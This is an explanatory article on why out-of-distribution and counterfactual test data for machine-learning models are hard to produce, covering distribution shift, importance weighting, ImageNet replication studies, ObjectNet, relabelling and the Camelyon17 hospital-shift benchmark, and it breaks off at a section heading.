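# Out-of-distribution and counterfactual test data for machine-learning models: why it is hard to produce and what is done instead

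## What a test set can and cannot show about new conditions

Out-of-distribution test data differ systematically from a machine-learning model's training data. They may come from another hospital, year or make of camera. Counterfactual test data show what would have been observed under conditions that never occurred, such as the same photograph with a different background, or the repayment record of a loan applicant whom the bank turned down. Developers want both kinds because most models are eventually used on data that differ from their training data in some way. Such data are hard to get, partly because of how the field normally tests its models.

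### The random split

A machine-learning model is a program whose developers fit its behaviour to examples instead of writing out rules. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as an X-ray image, with a label giving the correct answer, such as "fracture". The developers adjust the model until its answers match the labels. A good match on the training examples proves little, because a large model can memorise them, so the developers hold back some of the data as a test set and measure accuracy (the share of correct answers) on that. Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* presents this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on, with developers free to do anything with the training set and models ranked on the test set. A benchmark is a shared test of this kind with an agreed score.

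MLVU's *Model Evaluation*, a university lecture, recommends a random split with at least 500 test examples, left untouched until the end. With 500 examples, a model that is right 80% of the time will score within about 3.5 percentage points of 80% on 19 out of 20 random test sets. With 50 examples, the margin grows to about 11 points.

All of this assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the cases the model meets later come from one distribution. A distribution, written p(x, y), describes how often each input x occurs with each label y, the correct answer. This is usually called the IID assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"), and Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that real applications can hardly guarantee it. A random split ensures that the training and test sets share a distribution,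 but not that next year's cases will share it too. If they don't, the margin of 3.5 points has no bearing on them, and a larger test set only makes the estimate for the old conditions more precise.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. When the startup asked for help, it was told that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, because students and patients differ in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and many other factors unrelated to the disease. A random split of those samples would have put students and patients in both halves, so the held-out accuracy would have been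 very high without showing whether the test could distinguish a sick older man from a healthy one.

Less drastic cases are common. Liao, Taori and Schmidt (2022), in *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, list several, including question-answering models trained on Wikipedia passages that did poorly on Reddit posts and New York Times articles. They describe such results as lacking "external validity", a term borrowed from other sciences, which here means that a result on one data set carries over to another data set for the same task.

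### Four kinds of shift

"Out-of-distribution" is a relative term. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* notes that an item foreign to one data set may be ordinary in another. The term is also loose, and Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that people may mistake progress on a limited kind of difference for progress on out-of-distribution data in general. It therefore helps to ask what has changed between the training distribution (the source) and the later one (the target), and what has stayed the same.

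In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the correct answer for a given input stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

Label shift is a change in how often each answer is the correct one, while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. During an influenza epidemic, for example, a clinic sees many more influenza patients than in summer, but their symptoms are much the same.

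Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a model that has learned one state's word for a picture of a cola will mislabel the same picture in a state that uses a different word.

With subpopulation shift, the same groups are present before and after but in different proportions. For example, a speech recogniser may be trained on recordings of young adults and a few pensioners, then used in a retirement home. According to Yu and colleagues, the main measure on test sets for this kind of shift is accuracy on the worst-served group, since average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on a small group is low.

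These categories overlap. A change in the proportion of pensioners is also a covariate shift if the right transcription of a recording does not depend on who is speaking. The categories differ in which part of the distribution is assumed to be stable. As a rule of thumb, *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Real changes may fit neither assumption, and *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses a broader class that amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

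A shift is especially harmful when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies the correct answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the standard example. If the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and the camels on sand, a model can score well by using the ground to tell them apart. A random split doesn't reveal this shortcut, because the cows in the test pictures also stand on grass.

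### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

One way to expose the shortcut is to take a picture of a cow, replace the grass with sand and see whether the model's answer changes. The edited picture is a counterfactual example. In other fields, "counterfactual" refers to something else, and the difference greatly affects what data can be collected.

In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) trace both uses to the same kind of if–then statement, one whose "if" part is untrue. Researchers who explain a model's predictions focus on the "if" part and ask which change to the input would have changed the output. Causal inference researchers, who estimate the effects of treatments and policies, focus on the "then" part and ask what would have happened to a person under another treatment. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives examples of both, including a patient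 who might have had a different therapy and an image with an edited background.

A person can make a test item by editing an existing picture or sentence. The work is slow, and the edit must leave everything else unchanged, but people can look at the result and agree on the right answer. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) explains that, for text, human editing is expensive and hard to scale, and that when an automatic edit changes the correct answer, somebody must either derive the new label from a rule of thumb or pay for relabelling.

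No amount of work can produce a counterfactual outcome. In notation that goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, each person i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) without it, and the effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Causal inference therefore relies on group averages, comparing people who had the treatment with people who did not. This works if the groups are alike in other respects, and random assignment makes them alike on average.

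Any proposal to change a decision rule involves both counterfactual outcomes and distribution shift. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) gives the example of restricting access to a treatment to 10% of individuals. A model for predicting health under that policy would need data collected while the policy was in force, but the existing records were collected without it.

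### What an informative test needs

A test under new conditions is informative if its items are new relative to the training data, have correct labels, resemble conditions in which the model may be used, and are numerous enough to give a stable score. Each requirement is manageable alone, but meeting one tends to make another harder to meet.

It is hard to ensure that test data are new to a model. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined tests in which models had to predict properties of materials from chemical or structural groups absent from their training data. The models did remarkably well. However, in the models' internal representations, many of the test materials lay inside the region that the training data already covered, and only a handful of the tests contained many materials outside it. Materials that a chemist would consider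 very different from the training data may therefore not be very different for the model. When a model has learned from much of the web, nobody outside the developer, and perhaps nobody inside, can say exactly what its training data contain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the usual out-of-distribution image tests no longer challenge CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. It gives contamination as a possible reason, meaning that the test images, or close relatives of them, may have been in the training data.

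A test set also becomes less novel as researchers use it. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) examined VQA-CP, then the standard out-of-distribution benchmark for answering questions about pictures. VQA-CP was built so that the common answers in the training set differed from those in the test set, and most published methods relied on knowing this. Where the usual training answer was "no", a method could raise its score by answering mostly "yes". Researchers also used the test set to choose between versions of their models, which in effect made it training data. Scores rose, but they were no longer evidence of how models would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

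The more test data differ from familiar material, the less certain their labels become, because the people labelling them have less experience with such data too. A radiologist labels scans from a new machine less confidently than scans from the old one, and under concept shift the old labelling rules are out of date. Hiring better experts, or several for each item, improves the labels but leaves money for fewer items.

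It is also hard to make test data both new and realistic. Random noise and scrambled pictures are new, but no customer will send them. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalise to data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so failure on such data is uninformative. Realistic new conditions are often rare or still in the future. If a situation arises once in a thousand cases, a random sample must contain about 500,000 cases to include 500 examples of it, and someone has to find them. Synthetic data remove the shortage, since a program can generate any number of items and often supply the right answers, but the data may not be realistic. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that methods that excelled on synthetic tasks still had large performance gaps on WILDS, a collection of ten data sets, including satellite pictures and tissue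 slides, with naturally occurring shifts.

A test can satisfy all four requirements and still miss the weakness it was designed to detect. On many benchmarks, models that do better on ordinary test data also do better on the shifted data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reject the interpretation that spurious correlations therefore seldom matter in practice. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a spurious feature, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still show the pattern. In the cow example, such a test set might contain cows from new countries that are still standing on grass, so a model that only detects grass would pass. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution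 Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* adds that the pattern can come from pooling examples, since its method found subsets of widely used benchmarks on which the pattern breaks down. Any search for bad subsets will find some, so this evidence depends heavily on the finding that the examples in these subsets are related in meaning and not just a scatter of unlucky items. The criticised benchmarks still measure how well a model does in the new countries, but they are poor evidence that it has learned what a cow is.

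### Reusing old labels by weighting

Often, data from the new conditions is already available and only the labels are missing. A hospital, for example, has this month's scans long before its doctors have settled the diagnoses. Importance weighting uses the old labelled examples to estimate the error rate on the new ones, counting each old example more or less heavily so that the old mix matches the new mix. If pensioners make up 10% of the old test set and 40% of the new users, each pensioner in the test set counts 0.40/0.10 = 4 times, and each younger person counts 0.60/0.90, or two-thirds of a time. The weighted error rate is the forecast for the new users, assuming the model errs as often within each age group as before.

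The weight of an example is its probability under the target distribution, pₜ, divided by its probability under the source distribution, pₛ. Under covariate shift, this reduces to pₜ(x)/pₛ(x), which can be estimated from inputs alone. The usual procedure, given in Dive into Deep Learning, is to mix source and target inputs in equal numbers, train a separate classifier to tell them apart, and use the odds it assigns to "target" as the weight, capped if necessary. An input that the classifier judges equally likely to come from either set gets a weight of one.

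Under label shift the weight is pₜ(y)/pₛ(y). The new label frequencies, pₜ(y), are unknown, but they can be worked out from the model's answers. The old test data show how often the model gives each answer for each true label, and the new data show how often it gives each answer overall. These figures define a small system of linear equations whose solution is the new label frequencies, provided that the model was reasonably accurate to begin with and that no new categories have appeared. A related method, for data that past decisions have filtered, bases the weights on the probability of each decision.

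Weighting cannot estimate performance on anything that can occur in the target but had no chance of occurring in the source. Its weight would be infinite, and the old test set has no example of it to weight. A collection of photographs that contains no cartoons gives no estimate for cartoons, however one weights the photographs. Tasche makes it a main assumption of the theory that the source fully covers the target, and concedes that this assumption is rather strong. Large finite weights cause a milder form of the same problem, because the forecast then depends heavily on a few old examples. Pensioners weighted four-fold still provide only as much information as their number in the old test set allows.

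### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Even with perfect coverage and unlimited data, the evaluator has to know which weights to use. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the data cannot supply this knowledge. In their Proposition 1, the evaluator knows the exact source distribution pₛ(x, y) and the exact distribution of target inputs pₜ(x), which is more than any finite sample provides, but does not know the target labels. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target is then identifiable (the available facts fix a single value for it) if and only if those facts and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possibility for pₜ(y|x), the probability of each label given each input.

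To prove this, first suppose that only one pₜ(y|x) is possible. The error rate then follows by direct calculation. Now suppose that two candidates, A and B, both fit everything known but differ on some inputs. With labels 0 and 1, we can build a classifier that answers 0 where label 1 is more likely under A than under B, and 1 where it is less likely. On every input where the candidates differ, this classifier is wrong more often under A than under B. Its error rate therefore has two possible values, and the data cannot show which is correct. The textbook gives an extreme example. If all cats became "dogs" overnight and all dogs became "cats", the stream of pictures would look exactly as it did before.

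Suppose x = 1 means that a patient has a fever and y = 1 that the patient has influenza. A model predicts y = x, so it diagnoses influenza whenever there is a fever. In the old, labelled data, half the patients have influenza. Fever is present in 90% of those with influenza and 30% of those without. Out of 100 patients, the model is wrong about the 15 who have a fever without influenza and the 5 who have influenza without a fever, an error rate of 20%. A new batch of patients then arrives without diagnoses, and only 36% of them have a fever, compared with 60% before. What is the model's error rate on the new batch?

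Perhaps a telephone service has begun to send many callers with fever elsewhere. That would be covariate shift, because fewer patients with fever come in, but those who do are as likely to have influenza as before. The weights are 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 for patients with fever and 0.64/0.40 = 1.6 for those without. The error rate becomes 0.6 × 15% + 1.6 × 5% = 17%.

The epidemic may instead be receding, which would be label shift. If q is the new share of patients with influenza, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.36, so q = 0.1. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for patients with influenza and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for those without. The error rate is 0.2 × 5% + 1.8 × 15% = 28%.

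| Out of 100 patients | Old data | New data if covariate shift | New data if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and influenza (model right) | 45 | 27 | 9 |
| Fever, no influenza (model wrong) | 15 | 9 | 27 |
| No fever, influenza (model wrong) | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| No fever, no influenza (model right) | 35 | 56 | 63 |
| Errors | 20 | 17 | 28 |

Both new columns contain 36 patients with fever and 64 without. The evaluator sees only these counts and so cannot tell whether the model has become slightly better or much worse. Even a million more unlabelled patients would not help. Under concept shift, any error rate from 0% to 100% is possible. The model makes no errors if fever has become a perfect sign of influenza, but it is wrong about every patient if a new virus now causes all the fevers and everyone without a fever has influenza.

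Ruling out that arbitrary kind of concept shift still does not determine the error rate. Suppose that the telephone service and the change in the epidemic may both have happened, the combination that Tasche studies. Covariate shift and label shift each leave the table's odds ratio, (45 × 35)/(15 × 5) = 21, unchanged, and so does one followed by the other. The new patients could then be divided in any way that gives 36 fevers and an odds ratio of 21, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 17% to just under 64%. It approaches the upper end if nearly everyone at the clinic has influenza, because the model misses all those without a fever.

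Garg and colleagues draw the corollary that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, including their own method, which relies on the model's confidence in its answers. They illustrate this with two bell curves, one for each label, and state that the covariate-shift and label-shift errors differ there for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. If the two labels are equally common in the source and the classifier puts its cut-off midway between the curves, both errors equal the source error rate. The proposition still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the two errors differ.

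The missing assumption has to come from outside the unlabelled data. Someone at the clinic may know about the telephone service, or someone may pay for labels, and a few well-chosen labels can be enough to distinguish the two explanations. Among patients with a fever, the model is wrong 25% of the time if the telephone service explains the change and 75% of the time if the epidemic is receding. If one of these explanations is right, influenza tests on 20 feverish patients would find about 5 errors in the first case and about 15 in the second.

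## Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

The most direct check on an old test score is to collect and label a second test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for two of the most widely used image classification benchmarks. They tried to draw the new images from the same distribution as the old ones. If they had succeeded, each model would have scored about the same on the old and new images, but every model scored lower on the new ones.

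ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its benchmark version has 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers normally report accuracy on the validation images because the labels of the official test set never became public. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck". By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years choosing between models by their scores on these images, so some of the apparent progress might have come from adapting models to those particular images.

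### Collecting the images

Almost all of ImageNet's validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so Recht and colleagues searched Flickr too, using the synonyms for each class as search terms. They used photographs from the year after July 2012, when the benchmark version came out, and from a second year for classes that ran short. They avoided ImageNet's own period because its makers might already have taken most of the good photographs, and near-duplicates would have been hard to spot. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models recognise. The searches produced 208,145 candidates.

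Many candidate pictures did not show the class in question. Like ImageNet's makers, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of one class and clicked on those that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who clicked on it is called its selection frequency. The grids also contained some pictures from the original validation set, so the team had selection frequencies for old and new pictures from the same workers.

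For each class, the researchers sorted the old images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If three in ten old teapot images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, so did three of the ten new ones. They then checked every new image themselves and replaced wrong ones and near-duplicates over 33 rounds. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old images. For CIFAR-10, one researcher picked new thumbnails from the same source collection, under the same keywords, and another checked them. That set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

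### The drop and its possible causes

For models from 2018 and earlier, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Model | Old set (%) | New set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
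| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (32,000) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line summarises the results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 80% on the old images should therefore score 88.8 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points. A model that scored 70% should score 57.5%, a drop of 12.5 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope was steeper, at 1.69.

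Recht and colleagues divide the difference between a model's scores on the old and new test sets into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the difference between its score on the old test images and its accuracy on the distribution they were drawn from. This gap grows if researchers have tuned the model to those images. The distribution gap is the difference between its accuracy on the old distribution and on the new one. The sampling gap, which they call the generalization gap, is the difference between its accuracy on the new distribution and its score on the new test images.

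Random sampling is far too small an effect to explain the drop, since a score on 10,000 images has a 95% margin of error of at most about one point. Adaptivity should have produced diminishing returns, because later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images. Their gains there should have carried over only in part, giving a slope below 1, but the slope was above 1 on both benchmarks. The authors acknowledge that adaptation could have added the same number of points to every model's drop without affecting the slope. They still consider a distribution gap the most likely explanation, and support this with two further versions of the new ImageNet set, drawn from the same candidates by other rules.

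| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets have hand-checked labels and come from the same site and years, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between them. A detail of the selection procedure therefore affected accuracy as much as the choice of model did across almost all the neural networks in the study.

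On CIFAR-10, the difference between old and new images was very hard to detect by other means. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest 5% of each set and did slightly better on the new images. The team also trained networks to tell old images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Importance weights based on such a classifier would have been about one for almost every old image, so a forecast based on them would have shown no drop in accuracy.

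### Noise in the selection step

Matching the selection frequencies was supposed to keep the new ImageNet set from being harder than the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching failed because ten workers give only a noisy measurement of an image's selection frequency.

They use coins to explain the problem. One pile contains trick coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. Someone who wants fair coins that "match" the trick coins flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 passes. The coins that pass have the same record as trick coins, but they will average five heads in their next ten flips.

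The share of workers who click on a picture is an estimate of its true frequency, the share who would click if a very large number of workers saw it. The raw Flickr results contained many poor pictures, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. If eight out of ten workers click on a Flickr picture, it is therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same eight clicks to be a mediocre picture that received unusually many clicks by chance. Pairing pictures by measured frequency thus produces a new set with lower true frequencies than the original.

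In a simple model, the error depends on the number of workers per picture, n. Suppose that the true frequencies follow a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β for raw Flickr pictures, and α + 1 and β for ImageNet. Then a share n/(n + α + β) of the selected set is distributed like ImageNet, and the rest like the unfiltered Flickr pool. With α = β = 2, ten workers per picture leave 4/14, or 29%, of the new set distributed like the raw pool. Forty workers leave 9%, and no finite number brings the share to zero.

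Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image in both sets to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the original measurements the new images had scored slightly higher. Both figures are much higher than in 2019, probably because the second team screened its workers for reliability, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable. However, when the team repeated the matching on the original data with five workers' answers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts.

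The last step was to estimate how models would have done on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies had matched those of the old set. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The size of the remaining drop depends on how one models the noise, but even a crude correction that treats the 40-worker frequencies as exact reduces the drop to 5.7 points. The slope of the line fell to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09, which weakens the argument against adaptivity but does not overturn it.

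Both teams therefore attribute most of the drop to a distribution gap. Engstrom and colleagues find that the sets differed in how readily people recognise the labelled object, and trace this to an unintended effect of how recognisability was measured. The 12-point drop is poor evidence that models of that period failed on new photographs as clear as the old ones. The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the sets, from adaptation to the old images, or from noise that the correction missed.

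### Photographing objects at odd angles

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, instead changes the conditions on purpose. Photographs on the web mostly show objects as people like to photograph them. *Objaverse* (2022) notes that few people would crouch behind a television to photograph it. Barbu and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph everyday objects with a mobile app, against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. Because the photographer knows what the object is, the label can be reliable even when the object is hard to recognise in the picture. This is difficult to achieve when strangers vote on the labels of pictures from the web.

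ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 categories. ImageNet shares 113 of these categories, which contain 18,574 of the images. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that ObjectNet's licence forbids tuning any model on the images and requires a one-pixel red border around any posted on the web. The border presumably makes stray copies easier to find.

Barbu and colleagues reported that leading models scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the two sets differ in more than the angle of the objects. ImageNet pictures often show a single object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered room with one labelled object. Borji drew a box around each labelled object and ran six models on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole pictures. For bananas,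 it rose from 27% to 70%. However, Borji's results on whole pictures were lower than the published ones, and the gain over the published results was only 10 to 15 points. Even after adding a generous 30 points to the published results, Borji found a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet.

*Objaverse*, which introduced a collection of 3D object models, used them to test how viewing angle affects image classifiers. It rendered each object from 12 random directions on a plain background to avoid clutter. Classifiers scored far lower on a single random view than when a correct answer on any of the 12 views counted. This comparison overstates the effect of angle, because 12 attempts would raise the score even if angle made no difference.

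### Accuracy on the line

Although accuracy dropped on ImageNetV2, a model's old score predicted its new one very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how general this pattern is, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts the points formed a nearly straight line, especially on a probit scale, which stretches both ends so that a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, 99.5% on CIFAR-10.1 and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line.

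Fitting the line requires labelled data from the new conditions. A related pattern in how often models agree with one another, called agreement on the line, can sometimes replace the labels.

Recht and colleagues had already suggested how such a line could arise. They assumed that each image has a difficulty τ and each model a skill s, and that the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). The probit scale inverts Φ, so accuracy on that scale is (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill. This holds for both test sets, so probit-scaled accuracy on one is a linear function of probit-scaled accuracy on the other.

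Suppose that the new images are harder on average but their difficulties are equally spread out. Every model's accuracy then falls by the same distance on the probit scale. The fall from 80% to 68.6% is a distance of 0.36, which would also take a model from 60% to 46%, or from 95% to 90%. The stronger models lose fewer percentage points because of the shape of the curve. A harder test set would therefore produce a slope above 1 on the ordinary percentage scale even if the models had not adapted to the old images, so such a slope does not rule out some adaptation.

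The explanation assumes that all models find the same images difficult. If models rely on different features, their scores may not follow the line. The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the pattern, and the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. That figure rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. The pattern was also weaker for one way of dividing a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras.

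Models first trained on other data sometimes fall on a different line. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10 without training them on it, so the models had not been fitted to the old CIFAR-10 images. They still scored lower on the new images than on the old ones, but the gap was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10. The original drop therefore seems to come partly from fitting the old distribution and partly from the new images being harder for current methods generally.

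Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks with this pattern may test the wrong shift, and their criticism fits ImageNetV2 well. The new set uses ImageNet's search terms, source and selection task, so a background that usually accompanies a class in the old set probably accompanies it in the new one too. ObjectNet is harder to explain this way. Its photographers put objects in unusual places, but Miller and colleagues note that earlier work found the same linear pattern there. Better models may depend less on backgrounds, or the models in that work may all have relied on backgrounds to a similar degree because they learned from much the same pictures.

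### What relabelling changes

The studies from 2019 to 2021 mostly assumed that ImageNet's own labels were correct. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the old labels were wrong. That figure includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and any of those classes counts as correct under the new labels.

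Correcting the labels changes some models' scores much more than others'. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, scores 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, rises from 72.54% to 77.64%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same contrast after relabelling 625 of the classes. The older GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02 stayed at about 90%.

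EVA-02 scores no higher with the new labels, even though they are both more accurate and more lenient. The published figures suggest that this is because it loses credit for repeating mistakes in the old labels. About 4,150 images had a wrong label but show something from another of the 1,000 classes. EVA-02's scores imply that it gave the old, wrong label for at least a third of them. Some of these errors may be ordinary confusions, such as between two species of snake that look alike. But among mislabelled images with a single correct class, GPT-5.4 is right more often than EVA-02 (46% against 36%), even though it is weaker overall. EVA-02 has probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling patterns, which raises its score on a test set labelled in the same way.

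The new annotations also mark where each object is, which is relevant to the ObjectNet dispute. Cropping ImageNet pictures to their largest object lowered the accuracy of every model tested by 6 to 11 points. So the surroundings help models on ImageNet, whereas Borji found that they hurt on ObjectNet. Cropping the pictures in both sets would probably leave a smaller accuracy gap between them than Borji's figures suggest.

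ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet also contain label errors. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time by the new labels. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the label 11.15% of the time. If bad labels explain the excess, at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images are mislabelled, and the same calculation happens to give 436 for ObjectNet. Both figures are minimums only if the two models' shared answers are as reliable on these test sets as on ImageNet. If ImageNetV2 is harder, some of the excess is the models' own error, and the true number of bad labels could be lower than 436.

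In the same counts, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agree with each other and with the label on about 60% of all ImageNetV2 images and about 58% of images in the ObjectNet categories shared with ImageNet. Each model's accuracy on each set is therefore at least that high. A 2019 model that scored 83% on ImageNet and lost 40 points would have reached only 43% on ObjectNet. But neither GPT-5.4 nor SigLIP2-g learned mainly from ImageNet, and both test sets have been public since 2019, so the sets may not be out-of-distribution for such models.

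The new ImageNet labels are not final either. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 validation images that the annotators had marked as uncertain or as belonging to no class. Using reverse image search and suggestions from GPT-5.4, they confirmed that 655 show something outside the 1,000 classes and found that another 962 belong to one of the classes. The annotators could not settle on a label for the other 980.

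## Medical models tested on other hospitals and on edited scans

ObjectNet's makers created a distribution shift by instructing photographers. In medicine, a shift occurs whenever a model is used at a hospital that did not supply its training data. Testing the model under that shift requires scans from the new hospital and specialists to label them. Developers who cannot get these can make counterfactual examples by editing the scans they already have.

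### Tumour slides from five hospitals

Camelyon17, the tissue collection on which equally accurate models diverged widely at a new hospital, consists of lymph node sections from breast cancer patients, which pathologists examine to see whether the cancer has spread. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, describe gathering 1,000 slides from five Dutch medical centres. An ethics committee approved the work and waived the need for patients' consent. Experienced observers outlined the tumours on only 50 slides, ten from each centre, and a second person checked the outlines, using a neighbouring tissue section stained to make tumour cells easier to see.

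Slides from different hospitals look different mainly because laboratories stain tissue differently. Scanners vary too, although three of the five centres' slides were scanned on the same machine. The patients may also differ in age or in how advanced their disease is.

For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cut the 50 outlined slides into about 450,000 small square patches. A model has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Half the patches in each set have tumour in the centre, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

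| Patches | Source | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 slides from three hospitals | 302,436 | – |
| Familiar hospitals | The same 30 slides | 33,560 | 93.2 |
| Validation | 10 slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 | 84.9 |
| Test | 10 slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 | 70.3 |

The accuracies are averages over ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the runs, and a run's accuracy at the fourth hospital poorly predicted its accuracy at the fifth.

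The differences between these hospitals arose naturally, but the test is selective. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. They also equalised the number of tumour and normal patches, which removed any label shift, though a real move between hospitals would often involve one. The team included a data set in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. They explain in an account for the Stanford AI Lab that they also looked at data from driving, policing and computational biology, but either saw no substantial drop or traced the differences to something other than a shift. The gaps in WILDS are therefore evidence of how much a natural shift can hurt performance, but little evidence of its usual effect.

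### Is the new hospital just harder?

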